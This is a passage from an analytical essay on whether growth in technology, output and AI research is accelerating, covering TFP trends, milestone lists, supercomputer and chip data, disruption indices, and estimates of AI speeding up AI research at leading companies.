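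Jones and colleagues reach a different value for φ, close to 0, because they look only at the path of technology and not at the number of researchers. A φ of 0 would fit a constant yearly gain if research effort had also been constant. But effort clearly rose, so the true value is probably well below 0. How far below depends on how much of the measured rise was real. If effort increased only fivefold, φ would be about −1.

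### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Jones and colleagues argue that TFP, the usual stand-in for technology, rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so nobody should have expected its percentage growth rate to stay constant. If we set American TFP to 100 in 1947, it has since risen by about 2.5 points a year. That same gain amounted to 2.5% growth at the start, 1.25% after 40 years and 1% after 60.

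In an informal version of their test, they fitted a straight line and an exponential to American TFP from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. The straight line stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential ended up much too high. If TFP grows along a straight line, the gap between the exponential and actual TFP needs no explanation, though economists usually describe it as a productivity slowdown that does.

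In their main test, they made ten-year forecasts from 1890 onwards, letting the yearly gain in one model and the growth rate in the other drift over time. They initially favoured the exponential, giving constant gains only a 10% probability. That probability barely moved until the 1970s, then climbed to nearly 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. They also compared point forecasts, and the exponential's average squared error was more than twice that of the constant-gains model.

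The result holds outside the United States too. In data for 23 countries from 1950 to 2022, the straight line had a smaller forecast error than the exponential in 22, and in the median country its error was a little over half as large. Greece is the exception in the country figures, although the paper's text names Ireland. TFP also rose almost in a straight line in Taiwan and South Korea, even during what economists call their miracle growth years. The evidence from China was ambiguous, with a sharp break around 1980 and some acceleration between 2000 and 2010.

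Professional forecasters seem to have reached a similar view without saying so. Jones and colleagues took ten-year forecasts of American output per hour, made between 1992 and 2022, and found that they implied TFP growth much closer to a constant amount than to a constant percentage. Where the forecasts differed from a straight-line projection, the projection was usually more accurate, especially between 2010 and 2020.

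Constant gains in technology don't mean that living standards rise in a straight line. Better technology makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it, which raises output further. If equipment and buildings earn a third of all income, the result is:

output per hour ∝ A^1.5

When technology doubles, output per hour rises about 2.8-fold. Output per hour goes up by a larger amount each year, but its percentage growth falls. In the growth equation, B is −1 for technology and about −0.67 for output per hour, and both values mean that percentage growth slows.

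This is strong evidence against steady exponential growth in technology since the Second World War. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line, because Jones and colleagues say they couldn't reject a path that bends upwards slightly. It also doesn't show that the yearly gain will stay constant, since that gain jumped in the 1930s. The two models are barely distinguishable using only the figures from 1909 to 1949, which the economist Robert Solow used in his work on growth.

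If they are right, the percentage growth of American technology was already bound to fall after the jump of the 1930s, and the 1960s were not a turning point for it. The question is then why no comparable jump has followed.

### Ended, or paused?

Charles Jones's equation illustrates Roodman's point that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is steady only if φ is exactly 1. A higher φ makes growth accelerate to infinity at a finite date, and a lower one makes it slow down. If constant growth depends on such an exact value, the past sixty years may be an interruption in the acceleration.

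But growth can look steady for a long time if φ is near 1. Suppose technology grows by 2% a year and the number of researchers is fixed. If φ is 0.9, growth will still be about 1.7% a year after a century. If φ is 1.1, growth will have risen to 2.5%, and technology will take another 400 years to reach infinity. So a century of fairly steady growth doesn't require the improbable coincidence of φ being exactly 1. More importantly, growth has fallen since the 1960s, which the same theory easily explains if φ is below 1 and higher output no longer leads to more researchers.

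So the old explosion, in which more output supported more people and they produced more ideas, has ended, and population projections don't suggest that it will restart. Those who say it has only paused are making a different claim, that something other than people could turn output into research.

Society has already tried one substitute, training a much larger share of its people to do research. This probably prevented a steeper decline, but it didn't bring back acceleration, and the share gets harder to raise as it grows. Machines that could do research would not have that limit, because anyone with enough money could make more of them. Even then, growth would accelerate only if each improvement in technology increased research effort enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If φ is about −2, research effort would have to rise by more than 3% for every 1% improvement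 in technology, a threshold that even Kremer's farming loop would only just have reached.

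## Do other measures of progress give a different answer from output?

Population, output and productivity have all grown more slowly since the 1960s. People who think civilisation is still accelerating often reply that these are the wrong things to measure. They point to the pace of major inventions, the power of computers, the amount of research or benefits that nobody pays for.

### Lists of milestones

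The best-known argument of this kind is the "law of accelerating returns", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil set out in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil argued that each stage of evolution or technology supplies the tools for the next, so the stages come faster and faster. As evidence, he plotted the date of each major turning point in history against the time until the next one. One chart used a list by Theodore Modis that begins with the formation of the Milky Way. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently made a similar list, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

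Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, converted the gaps between milestones into rates, so that a gap of a hundred years becomes 0.01 milestones a year. Modis's list then closely fits a simple formula:

milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with infinity in 2027. Kurzweil called his curve exponential, but an exponential fits these dates badly.

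Under the formula, about 1.4 milestones occur each time the years remaining until 2029 halve. That means 1.4 between 1971 and 2000, and the same number between ten billion and five billion years ago. People's memories could produce the same pattern. Someone listing the turning points of their own life might choose events from ten years ago, three years ago, last year, four months ago and last month. The gaps between these events shrink towards zero at the present day, and would do so whatever the person's age. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found a similar pattern in history, warned in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007) that it might reflect how people remember events rather than how often they happen.

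If so, the date of infinity should tend to fall near the time of writing, and it often does. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a date of 1921, although a second version of the calculation gave 2025. In 2003 Panov got 2004, while Korotayev got 2027 from the same list by another method. These are only a few cases, but they don't suggest that the lists contain a reliable date.

Korotayev has many criticisms of how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones. He began to take their lists seriously because the two, compiled independently, gave nearly the same formula. But that agreement could come from a bias towards recent events, which two authors with similar educations may share. The close fit also comes partly from how the formula is constructed. It relates the gap after each milestone to all the time left until the formula reaches infinity, which includes that gap. If gaps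 shrink quickly, the next one makes up much of the total, so the two numbers have to rise and fall together.

In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) suggest a mechanism that could make the acceleration real. If new things come from combining old ones, each addition roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, so new things appear faster and faster. But as in Ord's work on generation times, they find that the process stays finite if it happens in separate steps. They also object to treating milestones and population as one process, because the number of people follows the hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate does, and the total rises much more slowly.

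Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in 2029 either. World population growth followed a curve of the same shape and then slowed, so he interprets 2029 as roughly the inflection point, when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. Modis interprets his own list similarly and puts the fastest change around 2000.

The lists of milestones can't confirm a slowdown, because they end before one would be visible. Korotayev's formula implies about five more milestones between 2000 and late 2026, each comparable to the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared. Whether those five have happened depends on who draws up the list.

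### Chips and supercomputers

Hardware is easier to measure, because we can count transistors and time calculations. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% or so a year for four decades, so growth didn't accelerate. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 had 80 billion transistors and its Blackwell chip of 2024 had 208 billion, but much of that increase comes from joining two pieces of silicon, each with only 30% more transistors than the H100.

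The TOP500, a useful record of computer performance, has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve a huge set of linear equations. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the performance of the 500th machine fell below its earlier trend after 2010, and that the performance of the fastest machine and the combined total did so after about 2013. He connects this with the approaching end of Moore's law, since engineers can't keep shrinking transistors for much longer.

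The table shows the combined performance of all 500 machines on later lists, in exaflop/s, or billions of billions of calculations per second. The June 2024 figure comes from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026), and the latest comes from *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

| Period | Total at end (exaflop/s) | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
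| June 1993 to November 2013 | 0.25 | 83% | 14 months |
| November 2013 to June 2024 | 8.21 | 39% | 25 months |
| June 2024 to November 2026 | 19.57 | 43% | 23 months |

So growth roughly halved around 2013, but it hasn't kept falling. If the earlier trend had continued, the total would now be about 630 exaflop/s, more than 30 times the actual figure.

The total rose by only 4.4% between the June 2026 list and the newest one, from November, and TOP500 (2026) counted just 27 new machines, by far the fewest ever. But people may be building large computers that don't appear on the list, since it includes only machines whose owners submit a result, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) points out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, says that running the test is a distraction for companies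 with private AI clusters.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world now has AI computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s, and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer gets 0.56 exaflop/s from 14,400 H100s. At that rate, 15 million would provide nearly 600 exaflop/s, about what the old TOP500 trend predicts. The match is partly a coincidence, because the trend covers only 500 machines while the estimate covers every AI chip in the world, and many AI chips are poor at the high-precision arithmetic that the TOP500 test requires. Still, the comparison shows how much hardware the list now leaves out.

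Precision also affects which machine is fastest. On a test that allows less precise arithmetic for most of the work, America's El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflop/s, over nine times its score on the standard test, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). China's LineShine, which leads the main ranking, came fourth.

AI computing power is therefore growing faster than the TOP500 ever did. But total computing power can rise because chips improve or because people buy more of them, and people are buying many more in the current boom. Spending can't outgrow the rest of the economy indefinitely. Performance per dollar is a better measure of technical progress, although total computing power better measures how much work computers can do.

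### Papers and patents

The number of scientific papers has grown by about 4% a year over the long run, doubling roughly every 17 years, according to *Growth rates of modern science* by Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021). This exponential growth in publications may have little to do with how much people discover, because researchers whose careers depend on publications have a reason to divide one result into several papers.

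Patents have a similar problem, because companies sometimes file them to block competitors. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of US patents grew exponentially, quickly until about 1860 and more slowly since. They also found that the number of categories the patent office uses to classify inventions grew linearly up to 1980. The same records can therefore show exponential or linear growth, depending on whether one counts patents or categories, but the growth rate doesn't rise over time in either case.

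Counting can't tell a breakthrough from a minor addition, so some researchers measure how a work changes what later authors cite. The idea is that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing its sources. For example, suppose that ten later papers cite a new paper, its sources or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the sources. The score is:

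(6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4

A score of 1 means the paper completely displaced its sources, and −1 means that later authors always cite them together.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated this score for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. If that is right, science produces breakthroughs at a fairly constant rate while the number of ordinary papers keeps growing. That would fit the constant yearly gains that Philippon found in productivity.

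Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the decline comes from faulty records. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, no later paper can be counted as citing its sources, so the paper scores 1 once anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes old papers look more disruptive. Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains after correcting for this. Reference lists have also got longer, which lowers scores because later papers are more likely to cite at least one of the sources. The finding is therefore too uncertain to show that science is slowing down, but nothing in this debate suggests that it is speeding up.

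### Benefits that nobody pays for

Kurzweil once expected the acceleration to show up in output. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it grew that fast only in 2004 and 2021, according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. There was a housing boom in 2004, and the growth in 2021 followed the pandemic recession.

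In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil argued that output leaves out most of the benefits of information technology. In 1963 his university bought a computer for $3.1 million, about $30 million in 2023 prices. A modern smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to output. Many digital services are free to users, so they add only what advertisers pay.

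Kurzweil estimated the missing value from the time people spend on these services. In 2020 about 186 million American adults used social media, and users spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that time is worth about $1,540 per person a year, or $287 billion in total. The same method values all social media at over $1 trillion a year, compared with advertising revenue of about $36 billion.

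This method probably overstates the gain. An hour on Facebook replaces an hour of something else, and if the user would otherwise have watched television, the benefit is only how much more they value Facebook. Even the full trillion dollars is about 5% of American output at the time. If it had built up from nothing over 15 years, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, far too little to make growth explosive.

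Output has always left out some benefits, including free radio programmes and much of the value of antibiotics. These omissions hide acceleration only if they are growing faster than output, and quickly enough to matter. FAI adds that some unmeasured benefits may reduce output, citing research in which better video games led young men to work less.

The smartphone comparison has a different weakness. A phone may do a hundred thousand times as many calculations as the old computer, but few people would pay $30 million for one. As FAI points out, each tenfold improvement in computing may be worth less to the buyer than the last.

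### How an explosion could disappear from output

Suppose an economy has two sectors, computing and everything else. Computing starts with 20% of spending, and its productivity grows by 20% a year in the first decade, 25% in the second, 30% in the third, 40% in the fourth and 50% after that. Productivity in everything else grows by 1% a year throughout, and the workforce stays the same size.

As computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it. Suppose its price falls to a quarter and people respond by buying twice as much, both measured relative to everything else. Their spending on it then halves relative to their other spending. Growth in total output is the average of the growth rates of computing and everything else, weighted by their shares of spending.

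| Year | Growth in computing productivity | Computing's share of spending | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 30% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 40% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 40 | 50% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

After 40 years, computing is about 23,000 times as productive, and its growth rate has more than doubled. But growth in total output has fallen from 4.8% to 1.1%, because almost all spending now goes to things that barely improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music become relatively expensive.

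The result depends on how people respond to lower prices. If they had bought four times as much computing each time its relative price fell to a quarter, its share would have stayed at 20%, and total output would be growing by 10.8% in year 40. If they had bought even more, computing would eventually have made up almost all of the economy. So falling prices hide an explosion only when people can't easily substitute the cheap product for other things.

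Someone can accept these figures and still hold that output captures all the progress. People in year 40 have more computing than they have uses for, but they still need houses, nurses and electricity, which have improved by only about 50% in 40 years. Output grows slowly because what these people can do is growing slowly. Even in the broad sense of intelligence, a 23,000-fold improvement in computers doesn't make a society 23,000 times as intelligent.

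Slow sectors can also limit computing, the fast one, because it needs factories and power. Vinding points out that electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient. However cheap computing becomes, even a perfect motor or pump could do only about 11% more work with the same electricity.

But consumers' spending on a technology isn't a good guide to how much it contributes to further improvement. Computing could make up 0.2% of spending and still perform most research tasks. If it did, slow growth in total output might hide a strengthening feedback loop, at least until the research began to improve housing, nursing and electricity as well. Output may correctly measure what people can do now, but it gives little warning of such a change.

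### Choosing a measure

There are so many measures that someone looking for either acceleration or stagnation can usually find a series that shows it. The best protection is to choose the measure, the period it covers and what counts as one unit before looking at the results. Milestone lists don't meet this condition, because their compilers choose the events already knowing the outcome.

The measure should also count something that helps produce the next improvement, such as the computing power used in research or the number of researchers. Hours spent on social media may really benefit the people who enjoy them, but they don't help anyone design a better chip.

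Finally, anyone using the measure should report its growth rate. The total performance of the TOP500 reached a record in November 2026, but a growing quantity sets a record at every measurement, even if its growth is slowing. The total's growth rate held up for twenty years after 1993, then halved and settled at about 40% a year. Anyone who now prefers to count AI chips instead, because they account for so much new hardware, should trace that series back through the same years and decide in advance what growth rate would count as a slowdown.

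## Has AI made the loop strong enough to restart the acceleration?

Growth stopped accelerating after extra output stopped leading to extra researchers. AI could restore that link, because software can now do some research, and anyone who can pay for more computers can run more copies of it. As of late 2026, AI has probably made AI research much faster in at least one leading company, but growth in world output hasn't picked up.

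Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert AI researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even a workforce of millions wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

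### A network of loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this race in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a semi-endogenous growth model, the kind Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Their version has many sectors instead of one, and research or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. They call this an innovation network.

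Two kinds of feedback speed up growth in the model. In the technological kind, better software helps engineers design better chips, which run more AI researchers, who improve the software. In the economic kind, better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. Diminishing returns slow growth as each sector uses up its easier ideas. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns.

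A network can pass this test even if every sector would fail alone. Suppose each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.4% in chips, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Each 1% improvement in chips leads to a 0.4% improvement in software and a further 0.3% in chips. The table shows the effects of a single 1% improvement in software over later rounds.

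| Round | Software without the network | Software in the network | Chips in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 0.64% | 0.80% | 0.44% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 0.82% | 0.45% |
| 4 | 0.41% | 0.83% | 0.46% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.53% |

With software alone, the percentage gains shrink each round, and with chips alone they would shrink even faster. With both together, each round's percentage gain is about 2% larger than the last, so growth accelerates. The economic feedback adds more links of the same kind, since money from any sector can pay for research in all of them.

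This is why a little automation outside software can matter so much. Davidson and his co-authors ran a simple simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. As with Roodman's date of 2047, something the model leaves out will become important before growth becomes infinite. The result also depends on AI doing all software research, which it doesn't yet do.

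### How strong the loop has to be

For a single technology, the condition comes down to one ratio:

returns ratio = returns to research labour ÷ difficulty of ideas

The top number is how much progress speeds up, in percent, when the research workforce grows by 1%. The bottom number is how much progress slows down, in percent, when the technology improves by 1%, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If AI does all the research, and a 1% improvement in software provides 1% more AI researchers, progress accelerates whenever the ratio is above 1.

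With illustrative central values of 1.40 for the returns to research labour and 1.01 for the difficulty of ideas, a 1% improvement in software speeds up progress by 1.40% through the larger workforce and slows it by 1.01% through harder ideas. The growth rate therefore rises by about 0.39%, which makes the scale exponent, B, about 0.39. That is lower than Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output, but software starts from a far higher growth rate. Each doubling of software efficiency would take about 76% as long as the one before, so if the first took a year, the whole infinite series would take about four years.

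Returns of 1.40 are generous, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts, which would put the number below 1. Halving both numbers halves B but leaves the ratio unchanged, so growth would still accelerate. The ratio therefore determines whether there is an explosion, and the separate numbers help determine how fast it is.

Chan and his co-authors cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But the estimates come from limited data, and the projection applies only once people no longer do any of the work.

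In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the loop's current strength. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computers if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been about 9%. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, though they think it has been getting stronger. They based the 9% on engineers' reports of their own speed-ups, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer.

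Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that models that count researchers in a single unit imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. If AI could do half the tasks, making it a thousand times more efficient would still leave the other half to people. If AI could do almost every task but became no more efficient, the same computers would have to spread their work over more tasks.

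An explosion therefore needs both to improve quickly. Tadepalli measures each by how many times it doubles when total research to date doubles.

| Source | What it measures | Needed for acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research productivity per index point | 15% | about 9% |
| Chan and colleagues, citing Ho and Whitfill | Returns ratio after full automation | above 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
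| Tadepalli | Capability returns | above 1 | 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency returns | above 1 | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) |

In Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each uncertain number at random, an explosion happens in 49% of runs. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. The 49% therefore mostly reflects outsiders' uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, which AI companies could measure.

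### What has happened inside AI companies

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

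METR's earlier doubling times ranged from about four to seven months, so there has been some acceleration, though not much compared with the four-month figure. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

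Each doubling may not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This unevenness may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it can't easily explain the growth since March 2025, because horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then.

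A stronger objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks. The benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September at an 80% success rate, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

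The gap is smaller if one accepts more failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, so the horizon for real work at around 50% success is perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. But someone has to find and repair the failures, and agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied. This slower growth matters more here than the gap, because a constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged.

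Researchers use AI much more than they did. By mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. That figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*), so it doesn't show that research went three or four times as fast. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment adds to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

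The most direct evidence comes from the AI developer Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks and looked at internal data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

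METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those numbers, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. But readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

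### Why a doubling takes so much

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and AI speeds up only the search for methods, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

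Finding methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress with the same computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for four to nine times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires more labour each month. Cotra thinks that after several months the speed-up might have to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close to that, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

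Cotra considers this alarming, because tenfold gains in labour suggest that AI is already doing most of the work, and a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, ten times the labour only doubles progress, because the rest of the process limits the gain.

A single doubling of the pace also isn't a self-sustaining acceleration. If progress settled at twice its old rate, that would be one jump to faster exponential growth, much like one of Hanson's modes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and otherwise unchanged progress, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those models do make a lasting change of pace more likely, but a year of data can't show that the pace will double again.

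METR's finding can be consistent with the 9% estimate from Cunningham and his co-authors for the same reason. AI can speed up research while progress still depends on companies buying more computers every year. The loop would sustain itself only if progress kept accelerating after companies stopped buying more.

### Bottlenecks inside AI research

Computing power for experiments is the most immediate limit. Suppose a useful test of a new method needs 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. If the largest runs become ten times as big and a company's computing power for experiments stays the same, it can run only a tenth as many tests, however many AI researchers it has. Chan and his co-authors say that, on the limited evidence available, an explosion through software alone would be impossible under these conditions. But they add that researchers can already predict some large-scale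 results from very small experiments, and may get better at it. Nobody has published the data that would settle this.

Companies could buy more computers, but electricity and money may limit how quickly they do so. A software-only explosion avoids these limits because, by definition, it needs no new hardware. But all the extra AI labour must then come from using existing computers more efficiently, and Tadepalli's results are more sensitive to efficiency than to any other number.

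Time is another limit. A large training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum generation time for that part of the loop. Developers can partly avoid this by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again, but Chan and his co-authors admit they have no direct evidence of how far that can go.

Some tasks may also stay with people. In assessments METR published in November, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI to code by letting it try many times and automatically checking the results. That works less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

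Tadepalli's model shows how much such tasks would hold research back. With unlimited computing power, the most research that people and AI could do together is:

maximum research = number of researchers × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When σ is 0, it can't make up for it at all, and automating 90% of tasks raises research at most tenfold, because every researcher moves to the remaining tenth. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the same automation could raise research about 370-fold. So a few tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent acceleration, provided that AI keeps taking over more of them. Davidson and his co-authors similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances quickly enough.

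In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questioned the assumption that self-improving AI would get better at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. He argued that ideas get harder to find, that any one bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in what computers can do, such as a roughly constant yearly rise in chess ratings.

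The returns ratio already accounts for the first point, since it divides by the difficulty of ideas. The chess example depends on the choice of scale, as Ord pointed out. But Thorstad also argued that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and he still seems right about that. So far researchers have a few uncertain estimates of the ratio and the example of one company whose pace roughly doubled for a year. None of this shows that acceleration would continue through the many further doublings that an explosion requires.

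### Faster research, slow growth in output

AI research may have sped up, but the world economy hasn't. The World Bank projects that growth in world output will fall from 2.9% in 2025 to 2.5% in 2026. Growth might have been slower still without AI, so these figures can't show how much AI has contributed. But any boost so far has been too small to restart the acceleration.

AI research can speed up while output grows slowly, partly because of how economists measure output. GDP leaves out imports, and much of the equipment in American data centres comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $80 million on imported equipment, only $20 million counts towards American GDP. A discovery that researchers give away also adds nothing to GDP by itself, however important it is.

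The effect on economic growth also depends on the size of the industry. If AI research made up 0.5% of the economy and its output doubled, valued at the old prices, total output would rise by 0.5%, once. Any larger effect would have to come from other industries using the results, which takes time. A company may need to reorganise its work before a better model saves it any money, and a new drug still needs trials.

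But delay may be only part of the explanation. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI that gets very good at making training more efficient could speed up its own development without getting much better at nursing, selling or building. Mathematics and coding also have the advantage that a computer can check answers quickly. So an explosion could take place inside AI research while most of the economy carried on much as before.

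### From AI research to society

Explosive progress in AI research would therefore not automatically cause explosive progress in society. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economists' models of what would happen if AI could do essentially all work. They found that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. If people still had to do the building, their pace could limit growth even if AI scientists were brilliant.

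Vinding's many-bottlenecks model gives a reason to expect a long wait. In this model, thinking is only one of many things that limit growth, along with energy, materials and equipment. Suppose output depends equally on ten inputs, and multiplying all ten by the same number multiplies output by that number. If AI makes one input a thousand times as plentiful and the rest stay the same, output only doubles. In a stricter version, where the scarcest input sets the limit, output might not rise at all.

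The reply is that AI could improve several inputs at once, because it could also help people to design power stations, run factories and control robots. If it made five of the ten inputs a thousand times as plentiful, output would rise about 32-fold. The network that Davidson and his co-authors describe works this way, which is why their result needs some automation outside software. The disagreement with Vinding is therefore mostly about how many inputs AI can expand, and how soon. So far the evidence favours Vinding for the economy as a whole, since the gains are concentrated in work that people do at a computer.

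The physical parts of the loop may be slow but still strong. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds are judgements, but they rise as the loop takes in more of the physical economy, where each round takes longer. If Forethought is right, chip production is the loop most likely to keep accelerating, but it would also take the longest to show up in the figures.

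## How early could an observer tell acceleration from steady growth?

When growth begins to accelerate, the first rises in the growth rate are too small to distinguish from its usual ups and downs. Economists have therefore looked for things that should change before output does, and mathematicians have worked out how much evidence a test would need. Their results suggest that an observer could detect an explosion under way, but probably not near its beginning.

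### Nordhaus's six tests

Growth of 20% a year would be a very late sign of acceleration. If the scale exponent, B, were 0.55, an economy growing that fast would be only nine years from infinite output. Yet William Nordhaus used 20% as the threshold for the Singularity in a 2017 manuscript of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The paper considers the idea, which he called the Singularity, that information technology and AI might cross some boundary after which economic growth would rise rapidly. Cotra chose a threshold of 20 to 30% for world output, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

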